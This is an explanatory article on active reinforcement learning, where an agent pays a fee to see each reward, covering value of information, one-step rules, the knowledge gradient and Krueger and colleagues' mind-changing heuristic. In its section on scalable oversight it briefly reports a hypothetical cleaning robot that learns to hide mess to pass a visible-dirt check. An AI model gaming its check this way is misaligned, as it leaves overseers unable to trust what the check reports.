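# Active reinforcement learning: deciding when to pay to see a reward

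## The problem of paying to see a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard theory assumes that the agent sees every reward. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward only if it pays a fixed fee, and at each step it must decide whether the fee is worth paying. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, gave the problem its name.

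Such fees arise wherever judging a result takes skilled labour or expensive equipment. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) starts from a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but paying doctors to establish whether one worked costs £5,000 for each further patient. After 200 patients the two look almost equally good, and the usual theory leaves the £5,000 out of the decision whether to continue the trial. Krueger and colleagues had in mind tasks such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation, where writing down a reward for every situation in advance may be prohibitively expensive. A person therefore grades the behaviour as it happens, and that person's time costs money.

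### A robot and a grader for hire

Suppose a robot sands tabletops in a workshop. At each step it is in one of two *states*, with either a fresh or a worn sheet of sandpaper, and it chooses an *action*. With a fresh sheet, it can sand the next tabletop fast or slowly. With a worn sheet, it can sand slowly or use the step to change the sheet. The state and action determine the *transition* probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state. Fast sanding wears out a fresh sheet half the time, and slow sanding does so one time in ten. The state and action also determine the chances of each possible *reward*. The reward is 1 if the sanded surface will take varnish and 0 if it won't, and it is always 0 when the robot changes the sheet.

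States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of choice over time. "Markov" means that the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, as the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains. If two worn sheets behaved differently because one had worn out quickly and the other slowly, "worn" would be too coarse a state.

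A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Finding a good policy takes some thought even when all the probabilities are known. Fast sanding might give slightly better surfaces and still be a mistake, because it uses up sheets and each change of sheet means one fewer finished tabletop.

How much the later tabletops matter depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps the agent has to consider. When the work has no fixed end, theorists usually *discount* future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ more concretely as the chance that the work stops after the current step, so γ = 0.9 suits a robot expected to run for about ten steps.

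So far this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Now suppose the robot's camera can show whether a sheet is fresh or worn, but not whether a surface will take varnish. A human finisher can find out by running a hand over the wood, but charges £3. If a good tabletop is worth £10, the *query cost* c is 0.3 in units of reward.

### The protocol and the objective

One step of active reinforcement learning runs as follows.

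1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. It picks a pair (a, q). Here a is an ordinary action, and q is 1 if the agent wants to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't.
3. It earns a reward r, whose probabilities depend on s and a. The choice of q has no effect on r.
4. If q = 1, the agent sees r and pays c. If q = 0, it sees a blank and pays nothing. Either way its net payoff is r − cq.
5. It sees the next state free of charge, and the cycle begins again.

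The fee is the same at every step, and the agent knows it beforehand. Krueger and colleagues have the agent commit to a query before it sees the next state, so the robot can't wait to find out whether the sheet has worn through. They also restrict queries to the current action, so the robot can't ask for an old grade later. The answer arrives at once, though they concede that keeping a person on call for instant answers is costly. A query reveals a single result rather than the probability behind it, so one good tabletop after fast sanding may have been luck.

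*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem in which agents pay to observe the state. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees the next state for free. The robot can therefore learn how quickly its sheets wear out by working, and it pays only to learn the quality of the surfaces.

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of its net payoffs:

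E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − c·qₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Schulze and Evans use the same sum without discounting, up to a fixed final step. Here is a short run of the sanding robot with c = 0.3:

| Step | Sheet | Action | q | Reward earned | Robot sees | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fresh | sand slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | fresh | sand fast | 0 | 1 | blank | 1 |
| 2 | worn | sand slowly | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

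With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.3) = 1.357. The robot never observes the reward for the ungraded tabletop, so it can only work out that the total is 1.357 if that tabletop was good and 0.457 if it was bad.

### Why an unseen reward still counts

An agent is credited even with rewards it never observes, because the reward stands for what the workshop wants, which is tabletops that take varnish, and a good tabletop is good whether or not anyone has graded it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The agent sees no more rewards, but its task is the same as before, since the supervisor would have gone on giving the same ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adopts the same convention for a related setting,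 in which agents see their reward on only a small fraction of occasions but are scored on all of them.

Counting only the rewards the agent sees would give it bad incentives. Suppose that only graded tabletops counted, and that the robot already knew that slow sanding succeeds nine times in ten. It would pay 0.3 to have every tabletop graded, netting 0.6 on average, even though it learned nothing from the grades. Under the actual objective, it skips the grades and earns 0.9 on average. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a similar example. An agent walks a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other, and it can see a coin's reward only after pushing a button, which has a cost. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, collecting a reward that the agent never sees.

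Unseen rewards are different from sparse ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Murphy calls a task's rewards *sparse* when they are zero for almost all states and actions. Sparse rewards make learning slow, but the agent still sees each zero and can learn from it. A robot that reads "0" after sanding fast has learned something about fast sanding, but it would have learned nothing from a blank. Unseen rewards also differ from *delayed* ones. A chess program that receives +1 for a win has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit, but it does see the result, whereas the robot never sees a grade it declines to buy.

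### Beliefs, and how a grade changes them

If the robot knew all its reward probabilities, it would never pay the finisher, because a query would cost c and provide no useful information. Paying can make sense only when the agent is uncertain, so the theory needs a way to represent uncertainty. The usual way is a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

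Let θ be the unknown chance that slow sanding on a fresh sheet gives a good surface. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent the robot's beliefs about θ. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). Beta(1, 1) is a natural starting point for a robot with no experience of sanding, because it treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its mean is 1/2.

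Now the robot pays for a grade and sees a success. It applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its old density at each θ by the probability of a success given that θ, then rescaling so that the total area is 1. The old density is 1 everywhere and the probability of a success is θ, so the product is θ. The area under that line is 1/2, so rescaling gives 2θ, the density of Beta(2,1). The robot's estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its probability that slow sanding works more often than not rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A failure would have given Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule, which is to add one to α for every success and one to β for every failure.

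Later grades change the estimate less, though the finisher still charges £3 for each. A robot with a Beta(60,40) belief puts the chance of success at 0.6, and seeing one more success raises that only to about 0.604.

Without a query, the robot's belief about the reward doesn't change. If the robot in the three-step run starts with a separate Beta(1,1) for each way of sanding, it ends with Beta(2,1) for slow sanding on a fresh sheet and Beta(1,2) for slow sanding on a worn one. It still holds Beta(1,1) for fast sanding, although that tabletop came out well. It did learn, without a query, that fast sanding wore out a sheet. Keeping the beliefs separate is a simplification. If the robot expected slow sanding to give similar results on fresh and worn sheets, it could learn about both from a grade for either, and so could make fewer queries. Schulze and Evans later made the belief part of the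 state, which turns the problem into planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

Researchers often score agents on this problem by their *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets, after subtracting query costs, than it would by always following the best policy without queries. One of Schulze and Evans's test tasks has two actions, which succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and a query cost of 0.5. Taking the better action adds nothing to expected regret without a query and 0.5 with one. Taking the worse action adds 0.6 without a query and 1.1 with one. Regret is a strict measure because following the best policy from the start requires knowledge that the agent must pay to acquire. An agent that starts without this knowledge can't expect to reach zero regret, because it has to lose some reward in order to learn.

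### When grades are free and when they cost too much

When c = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Seeing a reward can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, so the agent may as well set q = 1 at every step, and the objective becomes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

At the other extreme, the fee is so high that no grade could repay it. A grade bought now can improve only later choices, and each later reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the sanding robot can therefore gain at most 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the finisher charges more than £90 to inspect a £10 tabletop, the robot should never pay and should always act on its prior beliefs about the rewards.

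How well that works depends entirely on the prior. A robot that starts with Beta(1,1) for every kind of sanding will never change its sandpaper. It expects half the tabletops to turn out well whether the sheet is worn or fresh, and changing the sheet means giving up a tabletop. If worn paper ruins nearly every tabletop, the robot will keep ruining them without seeing the results.

Most cases of interest fall between these extremes, and in those cases the fee has to be weighed against what is at stake. Spending £5,000 per patient to settle a tiny difference between two treatments is expensive if only a few more people will ever receive them, but perhaps very little if millions will. In the workshop, suppose the robot is sure that slow sanding succeeds 60 per cent of the time, has a Beta(1,1) belief about fast sanding, and can ignore the wear on its sheets. One good grade for fast sanding would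 raise its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 and give it a reason to switch. After a bad grade, it would keep sanding slowly, as it would have done anyway. Whether the chance of a switch is worth 0.3 depends on how many tabletops are still to come.

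## Before 2016: the value of information and why one-step rules fail

Decision theorists could calculate the value of an observation long before active reinforcement learning was studied. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the method in 1961, and Ronald Howard named it "information value theory" in 1966. The value of an observation is how much better the agent expects to do by choosing after it instead of before it.

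The sanding robot is sure of 0.6 from slow sanding and has a Beta(1,1) belief about fast sanding. A grade for fast sanding has an even chance of being good, which would raise the robot's estimate for fast sanding to 2/3 and make it switch. The grade is therefore worth 1/2 × (2/3 − 0.6), or about 0.033, for every later tabletop. To get it, the robot pays 0.3 in fees and gives up 0.1 in expected reward by sanding a tabletop fast. The query is worthwhile if more than 12 tabletops are still to come.

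### The formula

Let θ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know, u(a, θ) for the payoff of action a, and y for the result of an observation Y. The value of information is

VOI(Y) = E_y[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | y] ] − max_a E[u(a, θ)].

To compute the first term, the agent finds the best action for each possible result and averages the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. The second term is the payoff of the best action without the observation. If the same choice will come up many times, the agent multiplies the difference by the number of later steps (or by their discounted sum). It then subtracts the query cost and any reward it gives up to make the observation.

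If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the observation has no value, even if it changes the agent's beliefs a good deal.

The formula also gives a ceiling, because no observation can be worth more than *perfect information*, which reveals θ itself. For fast sanding, perfect information is worth 0.08 per later tabletop. With three tabletops left, the ceiling is 0.24, which is less than the fee, so the robot can rule out a query without calculating how much it would learn from a single grade.

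### Good's argument that free information can't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent Bayesian agent never expects to do better by refusing a free observation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

To prove this, let a* be the action the agent would choose now. If it made the observation and then took a* anyway, its expected payoff would be the same as before, because its possible later beliefs average out to its present one. But after each result it can instead take whichever action then looks best, which is at least as good as a* given its updated beliefs. Averaging over the results, the agent expects to do at least as well as before, and strictly better if some possible result would make it prefer another action.

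Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same point geometrically. Plotting each action's expected payoff against the agent's belief gives a straight line. The best action's payoff is the highest line at each belief, so it forms a curve of straight stretches that bends upwards where one action overtakes another. An observation can move the agent's belief to either side of where it started. The average payoff rises if the possible new beliefs fall on both sides of a bend, and stays the same if they all fall on one straight stretch.

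Good's result assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, that it maximises expected payoff, and that observing something doesn't change it. Active reinforcement learning meets the last condition, since querying doesn't change the reward. The result holds on average, so a particular grade can still mislead the robot, which may adopt a bad method after a lucky success.

### Bayesian Q-learning

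*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) used the value of information to decide which actions a learning agent should try. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state s and action a, called the Q-value, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Bayesian Q-learning instead stores a probability distribution over each Q-value, so the agent can distinguish a well-tested estimate from a guess.

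The agent then asks what it would gain by learning the true Q-value, x, of one action. There are two cases.

- If the action is not the current favourite, the news matters only if x is higher than the favourite's expected value. The gain is the difference between them.
- If the action is the current favourite, the news matters only if x is lower than the runner-up's expected value. The gain is again the difference.

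Averaging the gain over the agent's belief about x gives the expected value of perfect information, VPI(s, a). The agent takes the action with the highest E[Q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a). This sum includes no fee because the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. Trying an action that looks inferior means expecting to lose some reward, and the action's lower E[Q(s, a)] already accounts for this loss.

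The rule is *myopic*, or one-step, because it values each piece of information as if no more would follow. It also treats one trial as if it gave perfect information, which Dearden and colleagues concede in a footnote is optimistic. For fast sanding, perfect information is worth 0.08 per tabletop, while one grade is worth 0.033.

Even with this optimism, the agent can stop trying an action for good. Suppose one action has a Q-value of exactly 60, while another's is 80 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7. The second has an expected value of 38 and a VPI of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Its total of 44 is less than 60, so the agent takes the first action and learns nothing about the second. If nothing else changes, it'll make the same choice on every later visit. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may "starve" actions, and suggest adding some randomness to the choice.

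In their experiments the rule mostly did well. They ran each method ten times on three small problems and compared the rewards collected in the second half of each run. In a maze with 264 states, where the agent had to pick up flags on its way to a goal, the better version of the rule averaged about 1,100. IEQL+, which adds a bonus for exploring, averaged 253, but a simple method that chooses at random with a preference for higher estimates reached 1,024. On a problem with two loops, the rule beat IEQL+ by 340 to 293. On a chain of states with the large reward at the far end, IEQL+ won by 2,557 to 2,417. The researchers tuned every method separately for each problem, and they warn that all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

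### When one success isn't enough

A one-step rule can fail completely for an agent that must pay to see its rewards. For example, an agent might have two actions, one safe and one risky. The safe action gives a known reward of 0.6 at every step. The risky action gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With probability 0.3 it is a good action that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and with probability 0.7 it is a bad one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A query to see the reward costs 1.

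The agent's odds that the risky action is good start at 3 to 7. A success is four times as likely from a good action as from a bad one, so each success multiplies the odds by 4. Each failure divides them by 4. The risky action becomes the better choice when the odds exceed 2 to 1.

| Grades seen | Odds that the risky action is good | Expected reward of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 to 7 | 0.38 |
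| one failure | 3 to 28 | 0.258 |
| one success | 12 to 7 | 0.579 |
| two successes | 48 to 7 | 0.724 |

After one query, the risky action is worth either 0.258 or 0.579. Both are below the safe action's 0.6, so the agent will choose the safe action whatever it sees, and the one-step rule values the query at zero. A longer horizon doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero, and neither does a lower fee. The agent declines to query, so its belief doesn't change and it declines again at every later step.

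In a plan that looks two queries ahead, the agent tries the risky action and pays to see the reward. If it sees a failure, it goes back to the safe action for good. If it sees a success, it queries once more and adopts the risky action only after a second success.

1. The first query costs 1 in fees and 0.6 − 0.38 = 0.22 in lost reward, or 1.22 in all.
2. The agent makes the second query with probability 0.38. That query costs 1 in fees and 0.6 − 0.579 = 0.021 in lost reward, which adds 0.38 × 1.021 = 0.388 to the expected cost. The total is 1.608.
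3. Both queries show a success with probability 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22. The agent then switches, and expects 0.724 − 0.6 = 0.124 more at each later step. Averaged over all outcomes, the gain is 0.22 × 0.124, or 0.0272 per later step.

Dividing 1.608 by 0.0272 gives 59.1, so the plan is worthwhile if there are about 60 or more later steps. With 1,000 later steps, its net gain is about 25.6, while the one-step rule gains nothing. About one switch in eight will be a mistake because a bad action sometimes succeeds twice in a row, but the calculation already accounts for these mistakes.

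The one-step rule can fail the sanding robot in the same way, even though it worked well at the start. If the robot's first grade for fast sanding is bad, its estimate for that method falls to 1/3. One good grade would raise the estimate only to 1/2, still below the 0.6 the robot gets from sanding slowly. Two good grades would make the methods equal, and the robot would need three to switch. Under the one-step rule, it therefore gives up on fast sanding after a single bad grade, when there is still a 16 per cent chance that fast sanding is the better method.

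### Why a little information is often worth nothing

Economists had already found a general result behind such cases. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. As Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, if a larger amount is worth something, then over some range each further unit must be worth more than the last. The value of information is therefore *non-concave*, meaning that it doesn't show diminishing returns throughout.

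This happens because the payoff curve has straight stretches. When an agent has a limited number of actions, each action is best over a whole region of beliefs. An agent well inside one of these regions can learn a little without changing its choice.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent on the border between two regions. If the safe action above gave a reward of 0.38, the two actions would be tied, and a single grade would be worth 0.38 × (0.579 − 0.38), or about 0.076 per later step. One grade has some value whenever the safe reward is between 0.258 and 0.579, but none at 0.6. The theorem also requires the amount of information to increase smoothly from zero, so it doesn't apply if the smallest available observation can already change the agent's choice of action.

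Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far an observation is expected to move the agent's belief, and lets the agent choose the most useful observation of a given size. The value of information then shows diminishing returns, and even a tiny amount is worth something. In the two-action example, the agent could choose a one per cent chance of learning the whole truth about the risky action over a guaranteed but weak hint, and that chance has a small positive value.

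This is a good point about information in general, but it doesn't much help an agent that pays to see rewards, because the agent can't choose the form its information takes. Each payment reveals one success or failure, so the agent has to count information in those units.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study an agent that has a fixed number of measurements to find the best of several alternatives. They show that the value of measuring is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once the agent has measured each alternative often enough. The value may follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off.

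One of their paradoxes is that an agent with many identical alternatives often does better by ignoring some of them completely. Suppose the agent above had two risky actions with the same prior, and two queries. If it spends one query on each action, neither estimate can rise above 0.579, and both queries are wasted. Spending both on the same action is worth 0.0272 per later step. An agent with a fixed query budget faces a similar difficulty, since it has to decide where to concentrate its queries as well as whether to make them.

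### Valuing a batch, and where that falls short

In operations research, the one-step rule is called the *knowledge gradient*. The agent makes the measurement that would most improve its final choice if no more measurements followed. For each alternative, Frazier and Powell's variant, KG(*), calculates the value of a batch of 1, 2, 3 or more measurements, divides it by the number of measurements, and keeps the highest average. According to Powell's reading guide, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, KG(*) gives good results when the S-curve is pronounced.

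The risky action shows how this works.

| Grades in the batch | Gain per later step | Average gain per grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0272 | 0.0136 |
| 3 | 0.0285 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.0415 | 0.0104 |
| 6 | 0.0493 | 0.0082 |
| 8 | 0.0537 | 0.0067 |

The gain cannot exceed 0.06, the value of perfect information. The third grade adds very little because the agent switches only when successes outnumber failures by at least two, which with three grades requires three successes. A batch of two gives the best average, so the agent no longer dismisses the risky action just because one grade is useless.

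But the batch calculation overestimates the plan's cost. It assumes that the agent will buy both grades whatever the first one shows, at a cost of 2 × 1.22 = 2.44. The agent would then need about 90 later steps to recover that cost. The real figure is about 60, because the agent can stop if the first grade is a failure, which happens 62 per cent of the time. With 75 steps to go, an agent using the batch calculation would wrongly decline to buy the first grade.

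A more serious problem arises when a choice depends on two different rewards. Suppose a new way of making tables has two stages, and each stage either always earns 0 or always earns 1, with equal probability. The present way earns 1.6 per table. If the agent learns that the first stage earns 1, it still expects only 1.5 from the new way, so it keeps the old one. Observing that reward again, even a hundred times, wouldn't help. But if the agent learns about both stages, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both earn 1, in which case it switches and gains 0.4 per table. Observing both rewards is therefore worth 0.1 per later table, even though observing only one of them is worth nothing, however often it is repeated. Such choices are common in Markov decision processes because a policy earns its rewards over many states and actions.

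### Querying too early

So far the one-step rule has led the robot to buy too little information, but it can also lead the robot to buy too soon. Suppose the workshop has a 0.3 chance of winning an order for oak tables. A grade for the robot's work on oak will be worth 5 if the workshop wins the order and nothing otherwise. The finisher now charges 1 for a grade. The customer will decide tomorrow, and the robot will see the decision for free.

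If the robot queries today, it expects to net 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. If it waits, it queries only if the order comes in, and expects to net 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2. The one-step rule still queries today. It values the grade correctly, at 1.5, but it compares querying now only with never querying, which nets 0. Discounting is unlikely to change which choice is better. With γ = 0.9, waiting still nets 1.08, and querying today is better only if γ is below about 0.42.

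Agents in active reinforcement learning will often be in this position because they see every new state for free. An agent that may never return to a part of its environment can wait to see whether it returns before paying to learn about the rewards there.

*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) shows that expecting free information can also lead an agent to buy more. For the agent with the risky action, one bought grade was worth nothing on its own. If the agent knew that a free grade for that action was coming, the bought grade would be worth up to 0.0272 per later step. The free grade supplies the second success that the bought one needs, whereas the customer's decision may make the oak grade unnecessary. A rule that looks only one step ahead can't tell these cases apart because it ignores what the agent will see next.

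### Where one-step rules do well

A one-step rule is exactly right at the agent's last chance to query. It is also a reasonable guide when each query is worth less than the one before, since a query that isn't worth making now won't become worthwhile as part of a longer series. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, proved a bound on how well the knowledge gradient does with a limited number of measurements, provided that information has such diminishing returns. They showed that this condition holds in a case with two alternatives. But it can fail with two alternatives, as it does for the safe and risky actions above, where the second grade is worth more than the first.

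Some encouraging evidence also comes from *bandit problems*, in which the agent has a single state and several actions with unknown rewards. Powell's reading guide describes work in which a version of the knowledge gradient came very close to the Gittins index, which is optimal for standard bandits with discounting. In these problems, however, the agent sees the reward of every action it takes, so it never has to weigh a separate fee and can't repeat an action without learning anything about it.

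The guide reports a proof that the knowledge gradient finds the best alternative with enough measurements. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) shows that it doesn't find it at the fastest possible rate, and proposes a correction. Neither result is much help for an agent that pays for each measurement, because such an agent should often stop well before it is certain which alternative is best.

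The more general remedy is to plan further ahead. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (2005) improved on the one-step rule of Dearden and colleagues by simulating several steps of action and learning before each choice. Looking two queries ahead is enough to solve the example with the risky action, but the computation grows quickly with each further step. Each pass-or-fail query doubles the number of possible histories, so ten queries produce 1,024 histories, before counting the choice of which actions to query.

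## 2016: seeing the reward becomes an action with a price

Active reinforcement learning grew out of attempts to train machines on human judgement. Some of those attempts kept the number of judgements low without putting a price on each one.

### A robot hand that asks for ratings

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand, over a series of rounds, to pick up a small, heavy box. A good grasp is hard to capture in a formula, but a person can recognise one, so an expert rated the robot's attempts on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. To save the expert's time, the robot learned to predict the ratings from the forces on its fingertips. It used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each estimate a standard deviation, σ, which is larger for attempts unlike any the expert has rated.

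1. The robot makes 15 attempts.
2. From all its attempts so far, it picks the one that looks most promising to have rated.
3. If the expert has already rated that attempt, the robot asks for nothing more in this round. It also stops asking if σ/√β is no higher than a threshold λ, where √β is the typical error in the expert's own ratings.
4. Otherwise it repeats the attempt in front of the expert, adds the rating to its data and goes back to step 2.
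5. Once it has stopped asking, it adjusts its policy using the predicted rating of every attempt.

The hand learned a good grasp in all three runs of 150 attempts, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third run used the most because a thumb joint failed and the hand had to look for a new kind of grasp that the expert had never rated.

The expert does all the work of giving these ratings, but the robot's objective is the same whether it asks for 6 or 60. A higher λ means fewer ratings, and the researchers set λ by hand. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved the number of ratings and made performance moderately worse. Without a price per rating, we can't tell whether the saved ratings were worth the lost performance.

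### Oversight on a budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general and calls it *scalable oversight*. Suppose designers want an office-cleaning robot to do whatever would please the user after a few hours of inspecting the result. Nobody has time to inspect every training run for that long. The designers can check for visible dirt instead, but a robot trained on that check may learn to hide the mess.

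The paper proposes *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. The idea came from an informal essay by co-author Paul Christiano, who thought that the cost of user feedback might be a lasting obstacle to some ways of controlling AI and was already hindering experiments. In the simplest version, the agent sees its reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes (complete runs of the task). In the active version, it can request the rewards that would be most useful to it. An agent learning an Atari game might request the number of points it got for blowing up an enemy ship, then the number for a bigger ship.

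In this framework, the burden of giving feedback still falls on the overseer. The agent should make few requests, but the framework doesn't specify how much reward a request is worth. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and perform simulated robot movements using human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their interactions.

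### Charging the agent

Krueger and colleagues deducted a fee from the agent's total reward each time it chose to see a reward. The agent therefore has to decide how much feedback is enough, and nobody needs to set a threshold or budget for it.

Unlike the robot hand, their agent can't ask for a rating of an earlier attempt. They argue that this restriction makes sense when the human judge can see something that the agent's description of the state leaves out. The agent's record of an earlier state would then be incomplete, so the judge has to be watching at the time.

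Their title has caused some confusion because Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008) had already published a paper called *Active Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent that starts with an expert's rough guess at an MDP. The agent calculates how much each transition probability or reward would have to change to alter its best policy, then explores where the smallest change would do so. For example, a surveillance helicopter needn't find out whether flying low causes a crash with probability 0.9 or 0.95, but it does need to know its chances of getting a good photograph. This is a different problem because the agent sees its rewards without paying.

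Paying to see rewards wasn't entirely new either. According to *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021), Seldin and colleagues studied "bandits with paid observations" in 2014. Their learner could pay to see the reward of any action, including ones it hadn't taken. Krueger and colleagues don't cite that work, but their version extends the problem from bandits to MDPs.

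### What the fee does to a bandit

Krueger and colleagues begin with bandits that have K actions, or *arms*, and n steps, and they measure agents by their regret, including query costs. The fee considerably increases worst-case regret. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average reward. It takes roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ while it learns. With a fee of c per observation, it pays about c/Δ². If it doesn't try to learn, it can lose Δ at every step, or Δn in all. The worst case is the gap at which learning and not learning lose about the same amount. That gap is about 1/√n in an ordinary bandit, which gives a regret of about √n, and about (c/n)^(1/3) with a fee, which gives a regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). Over 10,000 steps, the regret is about 100 without a fee and 460 with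 a fee of 1.

*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a lower bound of the same form when an adversary picks the rewards. With K arms, d separate situations, T steps and a fee of c, no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Because of the cube root, a fee eight times as high only doubles the bound.

The best strategy for a bandit does have a simple shape, which is to query for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't query now, it'll know exactly as much at the next step and have fewer steps left in which to use a grade. A query that isn't worth making now therefore won't be worth making later. (This argument fails in an MDP, where a new state can make a grade more valuable, as the order for oak tables did.)

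The hard part is deciding when to stop observing rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, the agent can summarise what it knows about an arm by counting successes and failures. Over n steps, K arms give 2K counts, each between 0 and n, so the number of possible beliefs grows as n^(2K). An exact calculation has to value each of them. With six arms and 10,000 steps, the bound is 10⁴⁸. Krueger and colleagues call the exact value of reward information intractable in this sense, but they don't prove that no faster method exists. For a fixed number of arms, the calculation is polynomial in n, but it is still infeasible in practice.

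One-step rules also fail because they stop too early, as they did with the risky action. An *index* can't work because it scores each arm without reference to the others, and the value of a grade for one arm depends on how good the others are.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that, at each step, compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with what the agent stands to lose if it is wrong.

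1. It estimates m, the number of queries in a row needed to bring the second-best arm's estimated reward level with the best arm's.
2. It calculates L, the regret it expects if it commits to the best-looking arm now and never queries again.
3. If c·m < α·L, it queries, and a standard bandit algorithm chooses the arm.
4. Otherwise it takes the best-looking arm for all the remaining steps and pays nothing more.

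The constant α is set by hand, and a higher α means more queries. For m they use

m = max{ 1, ⌈2 minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1)·Δᵢ)²⌉ },

where Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has observed arm i, Δᵢ is how far that arm's estimate trails the best one, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If the runner-up trails by 0.2 after 4 observations, m is 2. If it still trails by 0.2 after 20 observations, m is 36. They don't derive the formula, but it makes sense that a well-tested estimate should take longer to overturn.

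In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0.6 and a risky action, the fee is 1 and it takes two successes to change the agent's mind, so m = 2. If the agent commits to the safe action, there is a 0.3 chance that it is giving up 0.2 per step, so L is 0.06 for each remaining step. With α = 1, the heuristic tells the agent to query if at least 34 steps remain. This improves on a one-step rule, which would never query, but the full calculation put the break-even point at about 60 steps, so the heuristic queries when too few steps remain. It counts everything the agent could lose through ignorance, while two queries would recover less than half of that. Setting α to about 0.55 would correct the error here, but another problem would need a different value.

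Schulze and Evans later adapted the rule to MDPs. Their agent queries whenever c·μ < E·(Q_max − V), where E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is an upper bound on what any policy could earn in an episode, and V is the value of the best policy it knows. A hand-tuned constant μ replaces m, which is hard to estimate in an MDP.

### The bandit experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 steps on arms that pay 0 or 1, with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other ways of deciding when to query:

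- a version of the knowledge gradient that values several queries at once;
- querying at step t with probability 1/t;
- querying until the bandit algorithm has narrowed its choice to one arm.

The last two methods ignore the fee, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes did badly. Querying with probability 1/t, for example, buys about ten grades over the whole run at either price. The mind-changing heuristic was never quite the best, but it was more reliable than the others across the two prices.

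In a second test, one arm had a success rate of 0.7, one had 0.5 and four had 0.4, and each query cost 2. The test compared the heuristic with a rule that stops querying at a step fixed in advance. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret, and its results were much less sensitive to α than the fixed rule's were to the stopping step. This matters because an agent facing a new problem has no earlier runs on which to tune either number.

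### Choosing queries in an MDP

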